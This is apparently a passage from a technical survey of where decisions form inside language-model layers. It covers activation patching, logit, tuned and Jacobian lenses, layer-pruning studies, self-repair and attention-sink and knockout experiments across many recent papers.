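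In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to name the emotion in short descriptions of events. For each model, they kept at least 2,700 cases where its answer matched the human label. They then copied activations at the last token between descriptions with different emotions, patching either the whole hidden state or only the attention or MLP output. In the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, whole-state patches had no effect in early layers and usually transferred the emotion from about layer 10 upwards. Patches of attention outputs worked only at layers 9 to 11, and patches of MLP outputs only in slightly later layers. They call high success in the final layers "naturally an expected behavior" and base their conclusions on the earlier rise and on the attention and MLP patches. In a control task about syntax,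 the final layers mattered most, so the location of the peak depends on the task.

Tak and colleagues patched a window of five neighbouring layers at a time, which is nearly a third of the layers in the smallest model. Patching whole hidden states at the last position in this way is the same as patching only the top layer of the window, because each overwrite erases the one below it. When attention outputs are patched instead, the five contributions add up. The window makes weak effects visible, particularly in larger models, where smaller patches had little effect, but it locates those effects only to within a few layers.

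Patching can also show what a state contains before it contains the final word. In *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) gave models worked examples of a yes-or-no reasoning task. One prompt used the labels "true" and "false", and another used "cat" and "dog" in their place. The researchers copied the last token's state from a prompt whose answer was "true" into a prompt whose answer was "dog". If the state held only the word, the model should print "true". If it held the answer in a more abstract form, the rest of the model should convert that answer to the second prompt's labels and print "cat".

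In the 28-layer Gemma-7B, the rate of "cat" answers peaked around layers 18 to 20. Tao and colleagues used different test questions in the two prompts, so the model couldn't reach "cat" by solving its own question. They didn't patch the last layer because that would be "equivalent to replacing the output token". Larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B, also had layers where the state carried the answer without its label.

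*Look Before You Leap* describes an earlier stage, in which the last position's state holds the question but the model has not yet looked up the answer. The effect appeared in Pythia-2.8b, and it occurred in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, in models with up to 70 billion parameters. It also occurred when one prompt put the question before the story and the other put it after, so the state represents the question's meaning and not just its place in the text. In Pythia, the effect rose from zero to full strength between layers 14 and 15. The paper attributes this jump to attention, which moved the question to the last position after the model had already processed it at the question's own tokens.

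### A word that is its own answer position

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, swapped the model's state at an ambiguous word between sentences such as "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". They then counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those of the source sentence. In the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B, the overlap for unrelated meanings was about 30% for patches in early layers, 75% in middle layers and 95% in late layers. GPT-2 Small and the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B also reached about 95%.

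The late result is possible only if the experimenters read the next-token prediction at the ambiguous word itself. A late patch at "bank" could hardly affect a prediction made several words later, because few or no attention layers would remain to carry its effect there. High overlap near the top is therefore guaranteed, as it is at the answer-start position elsewhere. The early figure isn't a partial success either, since the experimenters selected pairs whose predictions overlapped by less than 40% without any patch. The curve is informative in the middle layers, where the patched state increasingly determines the prediction.

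Scott and colleagues also measured the cosine distance between the two states of each word (0 when the vectors point in the same direction). In Llama, the median distance rose from 0.48 in early layers to 0.55 in middle layers, then fell back to 0.48 in late layers. Swapping the late states changed the output far more than swapping the early ones, even though the median distance was the same, so the distance between two states is a poor guide to how much a swap will change the output.

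*Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) applied patching to four models that accept speech to test whether they use tone of voice. Speakers said the same words as a question or a statement, or with different emotions. In eight of eleven combinations of model and contrast, the logit lens separated the tones at the answer-start position with an AUROC of at least 0.81. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) In seven of the eleven, however, the models' answers were worse than when a written prompt stated the tone.

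Peng and Nuchged then replaced the answer-position state with one from a recording in a different tone, at the layer where the logit lens had worked best. The answer shifted towards that tone. They describe the effect as a general push in one direction, not a selective repair of wrong answers. A late swap at this position should move the answer wherever the model processes tone, so the shift alone is weak evidence about where that happens. Comparisons with the same patch in early layers, or with patches at other positions, give stronger evidence. More strikingly, the models did not fully use a distinction that was readable in the same state that produced their answer.

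### The handover and the plateau

Together, these experiments suggest that information about a fact or a conjunction first has its effect at the words that express it, and that attention moves the relevant part to the answer-start position in the middle layers or slightly later. From then on, a swap at that position changes the answer. The evidence for the first step is narrower, because only Meng and colleagues and Bhattacharyya and Wein patched content words as well as the last position. Wiegreffe, Tak and Tao and their colleagues swapped states at the last position, which shows when information arrives there but not when it stops mattering elsewhere.

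The layer of arrival varies a good deal:

| Task | Model | Layer from which a last-position swap carries the answer | Layers still to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Able" or "unable" | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | About 15 of 32 | 17 |
| Emotion in a description | Llama 3.2 1B | About 10 of 16 | 6 |
| Reasoning with changed labels | Gemma-7B | About 18 of 28, before the label word | 10 |
| Multiple-choice letter | Olmo 7B Instruct | 24 of 32 | 8 |
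| Lookup in a short story | Pythia-2.8b | 27 of 32 | 5 |

The studies used different thresholds and measures, so small differences between the rows mean little. Large differences probably reflect differences between the tasks. Choosing between "able" and "unable" requires combining a few words from the same sentence. To answer a question about a story, the last position in Pythia must first receive the question and then use it to find the right word in the text, so reading from the text remains useful well after layer 15. In *Look Before You Leap*, models usually reached the question-carrying stage earlier on simple copying tasks than on other tasks, but Llama 2 70B reached it at layers 39 to 43 of 80 on every task.

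The last column helps separate the guaranteed part of the late plateau from the rest. Patching the whole state is certain to succeed only after the final layer. In the "able" or "unable" task, 17 layers could have used the original "so" or "yet" to reverse the swapped decision, but they did not. That result depends on the model's trained weights, and different weights could have reversed the decision.

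Patching individual components suggests why the plateau holds. In Llama 3.2 1B, the attention outputs that carry the emotion are concentrated in a few layers. If later heads don't read the same information again, nothing undoes the swap. A long plateau is therefore good evidence that the model has finished collecting the information it needs for this choice. It is much weaker evidence that the late layers do anything important, since a layer that only passed the state along would score just as highly.

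### When early layers recover the most

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, report the opposite pattern, in which patching early layers corrected more failures than patching late ones. They added typos, scanning errors, stray capitals and other noise to school maths problems, and collected the problems that a model solved in the clean version but failed in the noisy one. They then inserted hidden states from the clean version into the noisy run, one layer at a time, and counted how many failures this corrected. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the correction rate was highest at layer 1 and stayed above the baseline only through layer 8. In the 32-layer Phi-3.5-mini, it peaked in layers 1 to 8. In the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B, patching corrected 73% of failures in the early third of the layers, 71% in the middle third and 42% in the late third. The last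 layer had the lowest rate of any single layer, at 26%.

Signs that the model would fail a problem appeared in the later layers. Labiosa and colleagues measured the cosine distance between the clean and noisy states for each problem, averaged over positions, and checked whether it was larger for problems the model went on to fail. In Phi-3.5, there was almost no difference through layer 14 for most kinds of noise. The difference emerged around layers 20 to 27 and peaked at layers 28 to 32, usually at 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations.

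The type of corruption explains the strong early recovery. Typos are scattered over the whole problem, so patching a single position in layer 1 would leave most of them in place. High recovery there makes sense only if the patch covers many positions at once, and in the earliest layers such a patch is almost the same as correcting the typos in the prompt. The swaps described above patched a single position, so patching the last token in an early layer was not guaranteed to have a similar effect.

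Late patches probably recover little because the answer is long. In the other studies a patch needs to change only one token, but here the model must write a whole solution, and every new token attends to the cached keys and values of the prompt. A patch after layer $\ell$ cleans the cache only for the layers above $\ell$. The keys and values of layers 1 to $\ell$ still come from the noisy text, and the model keeps attending to them for the rest of the solution. A patch after layer 1 therefore cleans nearly the whole cache, while a patch after the last layer cleans none of it and can affect the solution only through the first token. The late state should therefore have little effect on a long solution, even though it fully determines a one-word answer.

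The controls fit this account. When the experimenters inserted random noise instead of clean states, Qwen2.5-14B still recovered on 20.5% of its failed problems, presumably because any disturbance can change a written solution in a way that sometimes leads to the correct answer. The 26% recovery from patching the last layer is only slightly above that baseline.

The other control patched all layers at once, which should recover everything. It did in Phi-3.5, but recovered only 90% in Llama-3, 85% in Qwen2.5-14B and 67% or less in three other models. This is probably because typos change how words split into tokens, so clean and noisy positions no longer line up. Labiosa and colleagues treat results from the models below 80% as exploratory.

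In the middle of the Qwen curve, recovery peaked at 82% at layer 23, close to the 85% ceiling, even though patching there leaves the cached keys and values in the lower half of the layers noisy. That noise evidently does little harm once the upper half has clean input. If answer length explains the lower scores at late layers, the same patches should stay near the ceiling through the last layer on questions with one-token answers.

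The late failure signal is consistent with this because it measures a consequence of early damage. That damage can grow as it passes through the layers, so when a model is about to go wrong, its late states should differ more from the clean ones. Repair therefore works best early, even though failure is easiest to detect late. In Llama-3, the distance between clean and noisy states grows with depth while recovery falls, which is enough to produce the strong negative correlation (−0.72) that Labiosa and colleagues found between the two. The −0.88 in Phi-3.5 is harder to explain this way, since the distance there tends to shrink with depth. Neighbouring layers are so similar that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent points.

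Labiosa and colleagues also tested whether the layers with the highest recovery are good places for a lasting repair. They trained adapters, which are small add-on modules, on noisy problems, placing them in five layers at a time. In Llama-3, accuracy on noisy problems fell by 6.4 percentage points with adapters in layers 5 to 9 and by 2.5 points with adapters in layers 0 to 4. It rose by 1.1 points with adapters in layers 27 to 31. A patch inserts the exact clean state for one known problem, while an adapter has to apply a learned correction to every input. An error in an early layer also passes through all the layers above it.

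## What late layers add: the logit lens and layer removal

Researchers use two methods to study what late layers contribute to a decision, which whole-state swaps can't show. With the logit lens, they translate the state at every layer into words to see how the prediction develops. With layer removal, they take layers out and test what the model can no longer do. Their results seem to conflict. In some models the answer becomes readable only in the last quarter of the layers, yet others still do well on exam questions after losing almost half of their layers, mostly late ones.

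### Reading a prediction before the last layer

In full, the logit lens applies the model's last normalisation step and then the output matrix to an intermediate state:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The logit lens gives the model's output at the last layer and, at earlier layers, the prediction the model would make if it stopped there.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applied the lens to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a two-step question, where the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". Below a depth of about 58, scaled to run from 0 to 100, the top tokens were fragments such as "vah" and "valea". Above it, the intermediate result, "Mars", came to the top, followed by the answer, "red".

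The lower layers may have held relevant information even though the logit lens produced only fragments there. Training applies the output matrix only to the final state, so earlier states need not be in a form that the matrix can convert into meaningful logits. *LLM Microscope* (2025) also describes this mismatch. Suppose, leaving out normalisation, that each state consists of three numbers. The output matrix uses the first as the logit for "Canberra" and the second as the logit for "Paris", and does not use the third. At layer 10, the state is (0, 0, 4) if the question is about Australia and (0, 0, −4) if it is about France. Layer 15 adds the third number to the first and subtracts it from the second, so the state for Australia becomes (4, −4, 4).

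The logit lens gives each city a probability of 50% up to layer 14 and then gives "Canberra" 99.97% at layer 15. A probe could already have read the city from the third number at layer 10, and layer 15 only moved the answer to where the output matrix could use it. A sudden rise in a logit-lens curve can therefore mean either that the model has just worked out the answer or that it has just made an existing answer readable by the output matrix.

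### Lenses that translate the state first

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for this mismatch. It gives each layer a translator, consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$, that converts the state before the output matrix reads it:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

The logit lens is the special case where $A_\ell$ leaves the state unchanged and $b_\ell$ is zero. To train a translator, researchers run ordinary text through the model and adjust $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction $P$. They measure the gap by the KL divergence,

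$$D(P\,\|\,p_\ell) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{p_\ell(v)},$$

which is zero when the two predictions agree on every token $v$. This takes no labelled data, but a fair amount of text: *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) used about 65 million tokens for each of three models. In the toy example, the translator would learn to add the third number to the first and subtract it from the second, and would read "Canberra" at layer 10.

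However, the translator can use any clue that predicts the output, even one that the model's later layers ignore. On the Mars question, the tuned lens showed "red" from a depth of 38 onwards and skipped the step through Mars. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the offset $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt. The tuned lens's early predictions therefore contain very little information about the prompt.

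The main new lens of 2026 is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It uses measurement instead of training to find the translator. They calculate how a small change to the state at layer $\ell$ would shift the final states at that position and all later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t'\ge t}, \qquad p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

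In the toy example, $J_\ell$ makes the same correction as the tuned lens. The two would differ if the state had a fourth number that was high for questions about Australia but had no effect on later layers. The tuned lens could use that number in its prediction, but $J_\ell$ would give it no weight.

On the Mars question, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", starting at depths where the logit lens gave only fragments. Across six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate step, the Jacobian lens recovered that step most reliably, followed by the logit lens and then the tuned lens. On multi-step questions, deleting the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as deleting the direction from either of the other lenses. However, the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, and the Jacobian lens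 was worst through most of the network. A lens that predicts the output well therefore doesn't necessarily show how the model reaches it.

Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the Jacobian lens showed "orange" across a range of layers, but in the final layers it showed "edly", the rest of the word. They call the layers above a depth of about 92 "motor" layers because the states there mainly represent the token the model is about to write. The topic may still be present in those states at a lower rank, but anyone reading only the top tokens of the last layer would miss it.

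The method covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings in the first third of the model are mostly noise. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, accepts the main claims and expects the lens to be a "useful (but limited) tool" for investigating unusual behaviour. A LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports a failed replication on GPT-2, a much smaller model.

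A trained lens with a full translator matrix for a state of 4,096 numbers has about 17 million parameters. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) restrict the matrix to a simpler form with about 530,000, which let them train 482 lenses for the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, covering attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream. In their case studies, intervening on the components where a behaviour was most visible did not always have the most effect. For a similar reason, *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) pairs its logit-lens readings with interventions.

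### A forbidden word in the last six layers

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) combines the logit lens with patching to study why a model writes a word that the prompt forbids. The model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each of the 2,500 prompts has one natural answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and comes in two versions. The baseline version asks for a single English word, and the second also forbids the expected word.

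Rana calls the probability of that word in the baseline version, $P_0$, the "semantic pressure". Over 40,000 sampled answers, the chance that the model broke the ban roughly followed

$$p(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.95-2.76P_0}},$$

which is about 5% when $P_0$ is near 0 and 45% when it is near 1. Individual prompts varied widely around this curve.

For the analysis of the model's internals, Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word, which gave 624 failures. At high pressure ($P_0$ of at least 0.8), the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.90 in successes and by 0.19 in failures. Part of that gap follows from the definition of failure, which requires the word to stay likely. Attention to the ban didn't explain the difference, because the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93%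 of successes.

With the logit lens, the word's probability stayed near zero through layer 21 on every kind of prompt and rose between layers 22 and 27. Without the ban, high-pressure prompts from the two groups rose together, to 0.93 and 0.94. With the ban, the probability in successes peaked around layer 25 and then fell to 0.22, while in failures it climbed to 0.86. (These figures are for the word's first token, which other words can share.)

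Rana then split the word's final logit into the amounts that each attention and MLP part had added. In the last layer, on high-pressure prompts with the ban, the MLP added 9.7 in successes and 12.4 in failures, while attention subtracted 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures. Their net contribution was about 3 logits higher in failures, enough to raise the odds of the word more than twentyfold if the other logits stay the same.

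For the causal test, Rana ran 250 prompts with the ban and replaced the state at the answer-start position with the one from the baseline run, one layer at a time. The table gives the average change in the word's probability.

| Prompts | Layers 0–17 | Layers 18–19 | Layers 20–23 | Layers 24–25 | Layers 26–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | Less than 0.01 either way | +0.01 to +0.03 | +0.01 to +0.06 | +0.02 to +0.07 | +0.24 to +0.38 |
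| Failures | Less than 0.01 either way | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.05 to −0.14 | −0.14 to −0.15 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

The transformer architecture guarantees that a patch at layer 27 restores the baseline prediction, so the +0.38 is just the average amount by which the ban had lowered the word's probability. The patch at layer 25 is more informative because it gives the answer-start position a state from a run with no ban, yet raises the word's probability by at most 0.07. Layers 26 and 27 evidently bring back about four-fifths of the suppression.

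Only attention can bring information about the ban back in from the prompt. But replacing the attention output of any single layer changed the probability by at most 0.10, so the effect probably comes from several attention parts and the MLPs that respond to them. The softmax may also exaggerate the jump, because a rise of several logits barely changes a probability that is close to zero.

In failures, the patch lowered the word's probability, so the ban had raised it on average. Rana balanced the patching sample across levels of pressure, and in failures at low pressure, naming the word made it much more likely. The patch already had nearly its full effect by layer 24, so naming the word seems to raise its probability earlier than the ban lowers it. The results are good evidence that the last layers suppress the word when the ban works, but they don't show why suppression fails on other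 prompts. Strengthening the attention outputs of layers 26 and 27 in failing prompts would test whether suppression fails at those layers.

### Taking layers out

If late layers do this much, removing them should be costly. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, found that it often isn't. To remove $n$ layers, they look for the block that changes the state least, measured by the angle between the states before and after it at the last token:

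$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_{\ell,T}\cdot h_{\ell+n,T}}{\|h_{\ell,T}\|\,\|h_{\ell+n,T}\|}\right).$$

A distance of 0 means the block leaves the state's direction unchanged, and 0.5 means the states before and after it are at right angles. They delete the block with the smallest distance and connect the layers on either side. They "heal" the resulting model with a little more training on ordinary web text.

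The smallest distances were usually among the deeper layers. But blocks that included the last layer had distances at or near the maximum, so Gromov and colleagues advise never removing that layer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, accuracy stayed nearly flat as they removed more layers and then dropped suddenly to chance.

| Model | Share of layers removed when MMLU accuracy collapses |
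|---|---|
| Llama-2 family | 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen family | 20% |

The removed layers had been contributing something, since the model's loss on ordinary text rose steadily with each layer removed, even where exam scores stayed flat. In Llama-2-70B, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, also fell as soon as any layers were removed.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, found a similar divide after more thorough retraining. They removed 25% of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and retrained it on answers written by the intact model. The pruned model kept nearly 90% of its original performance on classification tasks, which are scored by comparing the probabilities of fixed options, but 63.4% on tasks that require writing out a solution, summary or program.

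Retraining the pruned models on GSM8K itself didn't close the gap. Llama improved from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model, and Qwen-2.5-7B improved from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Mistral-7B reached 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. Much more training may not be enough either. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth had half its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens, but after further fine-tuning it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original score.

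Part of the divide comes from how researchers score answers. Suppose the right option is B, and a damaged model gives "B" a probability of 10%, the other letters less than 5% each, and a stray line break 60%. A program that compares only the four letters marks the question correct, but the model would write a line break. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on MMLU by removing layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. When option probabilities were compared, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops in accuracy.

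Song and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning and long-range coherence. Part of the difference may instead arise because later layers help turn a preferred option into a usable answer. This would fit Gromov and colleagues' finding that their healed Llama-2-70B stayed robust on MMLU even when it had to write out its reasoning first, possibly because healing had restored its ability to produce well-formed text.

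### Work for the current token only

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured what later layers lose when an earlier one is missing. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten GSM8K problems. Let $c_\ell = h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$ be what layer $\ell$ adds to the stream, and $\bar c_\ell$ what it adds when the model skips some earlier layer. The effect of the skip on layer $\ell$ is then

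$$\frac{\|c_\ell - \bar c_\ell\|}{\|c_\ell\|}.$$

They took the largest value over all positions and problems, so that a layer the model rarely needs would still show up.

Skipping a layer in the second half at every position had little effect on what later layers added, but it changed the model's output about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The second-half layers therefore seem to make many separate adjustments to the prediction that build little on one another.

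In another version, they skipped the layer only up to a chosen position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half now had almost no effect, apart from a few layers near the very top. The architecture guarantees this only for the final layer, because later positions can't read its output. A layer halfway up has about 40 layers above it that could use its output at later positions, so its lack of effect is learned. In this model, most late layers influence the rest of an answer mainly through the token they help choose.

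The layer-skipping results are compatible with the "Mars" readings high up in Sonnet 4.5, because skipping a layer removes only what that layer adds, while a lens decodes everything in the stream, including what lower layers added. A concept can be visible at a depth of 80 even if no layer near there helped compute it.

Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that harder problems use more layers. The average depth of influential layers was the same for easy and difficult maths problems, and for questions with more or fewer steps. When they compared Qwen 2.5 models of different depths, the smaller model's states best predicted the larger model's states at the same relative depth, as if the larger model had spread the same computation over more layers.

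In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) repeated several of these tests on Qwen2.5 models. They defined the layer where refinement begins in three ways. The first is the layer where additions start to reinforce the existing state instead of cancelling parts of it. The second is the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens prediction and the final prediction falls below half its maximum. The third is the layer where the logit lens prediction's overlap with the final top five tokens exceeds 30%. The results below are for the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K.

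| Model | Layers | Additions start to reinforce | KL divergence halves | Top-five overlap exceeds 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 20 | 22 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 | 25 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 32 | 41 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 46 | 58 | 60 |

As a share of depth, each measure changes fairly little with model size, and the results on competition maths were similar. But the measures give different starting points for refinement. In the 32B model, it starts about 73% of the way through the layers by the first measure and 95% by the last. The claim that the second half of a model only refines its prediction is therefore too strong for this family. The lens measures may also give late starting points because the lens can't decode earlier states, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are somewhat unstable.

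Late layers may be used mainly to predict ordinary text. Csordás and colleagues trained some small models to predict both the questions and the answers of maths problems, and others to predict only the answers. The models trained only on answers used more of their layers to process the problems. Questions are hard to predict, and spreading probability sensibly over many possible next words may take up layers that could otherwise work on the problem. They compared the models on only four examples, so this finding is tentative.

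*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) also describes most layers as making small, similar updates. The location of the least important layers varies more in models that don't generate from left to right. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) ran the skipping test on protein sequence models and again found weak late layers, but the models that fill in sequences in any order also had a weak early region. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) found that most of the layers that LLaDA, a diffusion model, could do without were in the first 40–60% of its depth. LLaDA kept 94% of its GSM8K score with eight well-chosen layers skipped and 40% with eight consecutive layers skipped. Next-token training may therefore be part of the reason late layers are weak, although these models also differ in other ways.

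### When the rest of the model compensates

Removing a component can make it look less important than it is, because other parts of the model may compensate, an effect called self-repair. Suppose a head in layer 20 adds 3 to the logit of "Canberra", a head in layer 24 adds 0.5, and the rest of the model adds 1.5, for a total of 5. The later head adds more when the answer is still weak, so if the first head is removed, it adds 2.5. The logit then falls only from 5 to 4, which makes the first head's contribution look like 1 instead of 3.

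Normalisation can have a similar effect. It rescales the final state to a roughly fixed length, so removing a large addition scales up everything that remains.

*Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of self-repair from McGrath and colleagues (2023) and tests tokens in two ways to allow for it. The first test sets the states of chosen tokens to zero and leaves the rest intact. The second keeps the chosen tokens' states and sets the rest to zero, so no other position at that layer is left intact to act as a backup. Full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient in five of the twelve layers of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on logic puzzles, but in none of Gemma's layers.

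Only layers above a removed part can actively compensate for its loss. Middle layers have more layers above them than the last few do, so removal tests probably understate their importance more. The final layer has none above it, so the heavy damage from removing it is weak evidence that it contributes more than the others. Self-repair also can't explain why the layers just below the top seem dispensable, since few layers remain to compensate for them.

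Healing deliberately repairs a model by training it a little after layers are removed. When Gromov and colleagues removed the deepest layers of Llama-2-70B except the last one, accuracy fell quickly towards chance. After healing, accuracy was about as high as when they chose which layers to remove more carefully. The intact model had evidently been using those layers in some way, even if a little training could make up for their removal. A healed model's score measures what the remaining layers can learn to do, which may be more than they did originally.

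### Sharpening or computing, task by task

On simple lookups, late layers seem mostly to sharpen an answer that is already present. Song and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to retrieve a value from stored key-value pairs. Removing one of the first few layers cut accuracy by as much as 0.8, but removing a later one made almost no difference. The evidence on HellaSwag is less consistent. Song and colleagues found that removing middle and late layers from the same model lowered its score only slightly, while Gromov and colleagues found that any pruning lowered the score of Llama-2-70B.

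Results on ambiguous words such as "bank" also fit the sharpening account. Scott and colleagues found that the logit-lens predictions for a word's two meanings differ most in the final layers, after the hidden states for those meanings have become more alike. The model has already separated the meanings by then, and the late layers turn that distinction into different next-word predictions.

The forbidden-word task is the best evidence that late layers can compute part of a decision. In successful cases, the last two layers bring in information about the ban and suppress a word that was gaining probability. This is hard to call formatting, because the ban determines which answer the model gives.

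The layers that matter most for arithmetic differ between models. Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time and tested questions such as (7 + 5) − 6, scoring only the first answer token to exclude errors introduced by long solutions. Llama-3.1-8B failed most when they removed layers near the middle, while in Qwen-2.5-7B, removing deeper layers caused calculation errors. Late layers may therefore compute the result in one model and mostly pass it on in another.

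Results on written maths are harder to interpret, because a small change at each token can add up over a long solution. In Qwen3-8B, Song and colleagues found that removing single attention heads from the last of the 36 layers could cut GSM8K accuracy by about 0.6, and they call these "reasoning heads". But a head in the last layer can only affect which token comes next, not store an intermediate result for later tokens to read. It may copy the right digit or keep the solution in order. Running the model on a fixed, correct solution with the head removed would show which tokens the model gets wrong, and so which of these the head does.

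Some formatting requires computation too. To close brackets correctly, a model has to keep track of which ones are open. When Shrestha and colleagues removed layer 23 of the 28 layers in Qwen-2.5-7B, the model made many more errors in closing brackets, and a program with an unclosed bracket won't run. Removing layer 24 from Mistral-7B had a milder effect. The model still solved the problems but kept rambling after giving a valid answer.

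## When information reaches the answer position: evidence from attention

Late layers can use only what attention has brought to the answer-start position. Whole-state swaps show when the information has arrived, but not which words it came from. The easiest way to identify those words is to look at the attention weights, but these are often misleading.

### Attention sinks

Most models receive a special marker, the beginning-of-sequence token, at the start of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on this token in a typical prompt. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model, where the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer.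 Researchers call such a token an attention sink. It is the first token of the whole text, not the first token of the answer.

The beginning-of-sequence marker holds no information about the question because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself, so its state is the same in every prompt. Heads attend to it because their attention weights must sum to one, even when no other token holds useful information. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it attends to the marker, whose value vector is very short, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

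A made-up head at the answer-start position shows how far weights and contributions can differ. Each value here is a single number.

| Token | Attention weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| "capital" | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |
| "Australia" | 0.15 | 6 | 0.90 |

"Australia" contributes more than four-fifths of the output of 1.08, even though the marker has more than five times its attention weight.

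Models still depend on their sinks. When Barbero and colleagues removed the marker from Gemma 7B's input, attention spread more evenly over the other tokens, and replacing "greatest" with "best" changed the states at other positions much more than it did with the marker present. They argue that sinks limit how much deep models mix information between positions, which keeps the states from becoming too alike.

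An attention pattern that looks meaningful is weak evidence that a head matters. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes how Voita and colleagues removed each of the 48 heads in a translation model. Removing 17 caused substantial damage, and removing another 18 caused very little. Some heads with clear patterns were dispensable, while some with obscure patterns were critical.

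### Blocking attention between chosen positions

Attention knockout tests a route by closing it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced it to study how models recall facts. To stop position $t$ from reading position $t'$ at some layer, they set the attention score between the two to minus infinity in every head, before the softmax:

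$$\frac{q_t\cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt d} \;\rightarrow\; -\infty, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad a_{t,t'} = 0.$$

Blocking attention in a single layer often misses an effect, because the same information can move between positions in a neighbouring layer. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked attention in nine layers at a time in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL and five at a time in the 28-layer GPT-J.

"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tested about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model correctly continued with "Apple". Blocking attention from the last position to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention in earlier layers to the remaining words, which express the relation, cut it by 35–45%. Information about the relation reached the last position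 before information about the subject, regardless of which came first in the prompt.

Geva and colleagues applied the output matrix to the attention outputs at the last position to see what information it receives. In GPT-2 XL, the top token matched the model's eventual answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. By then, the subject's state held many related words, such as "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark" for "Iron Man". The eventual answer ranked only about 1,000th there on average, so the heads were selecting one attribute rather than copying the most prominent one. This would explain why information about the relation arrives first, since the last position needs it to select the right attribute.

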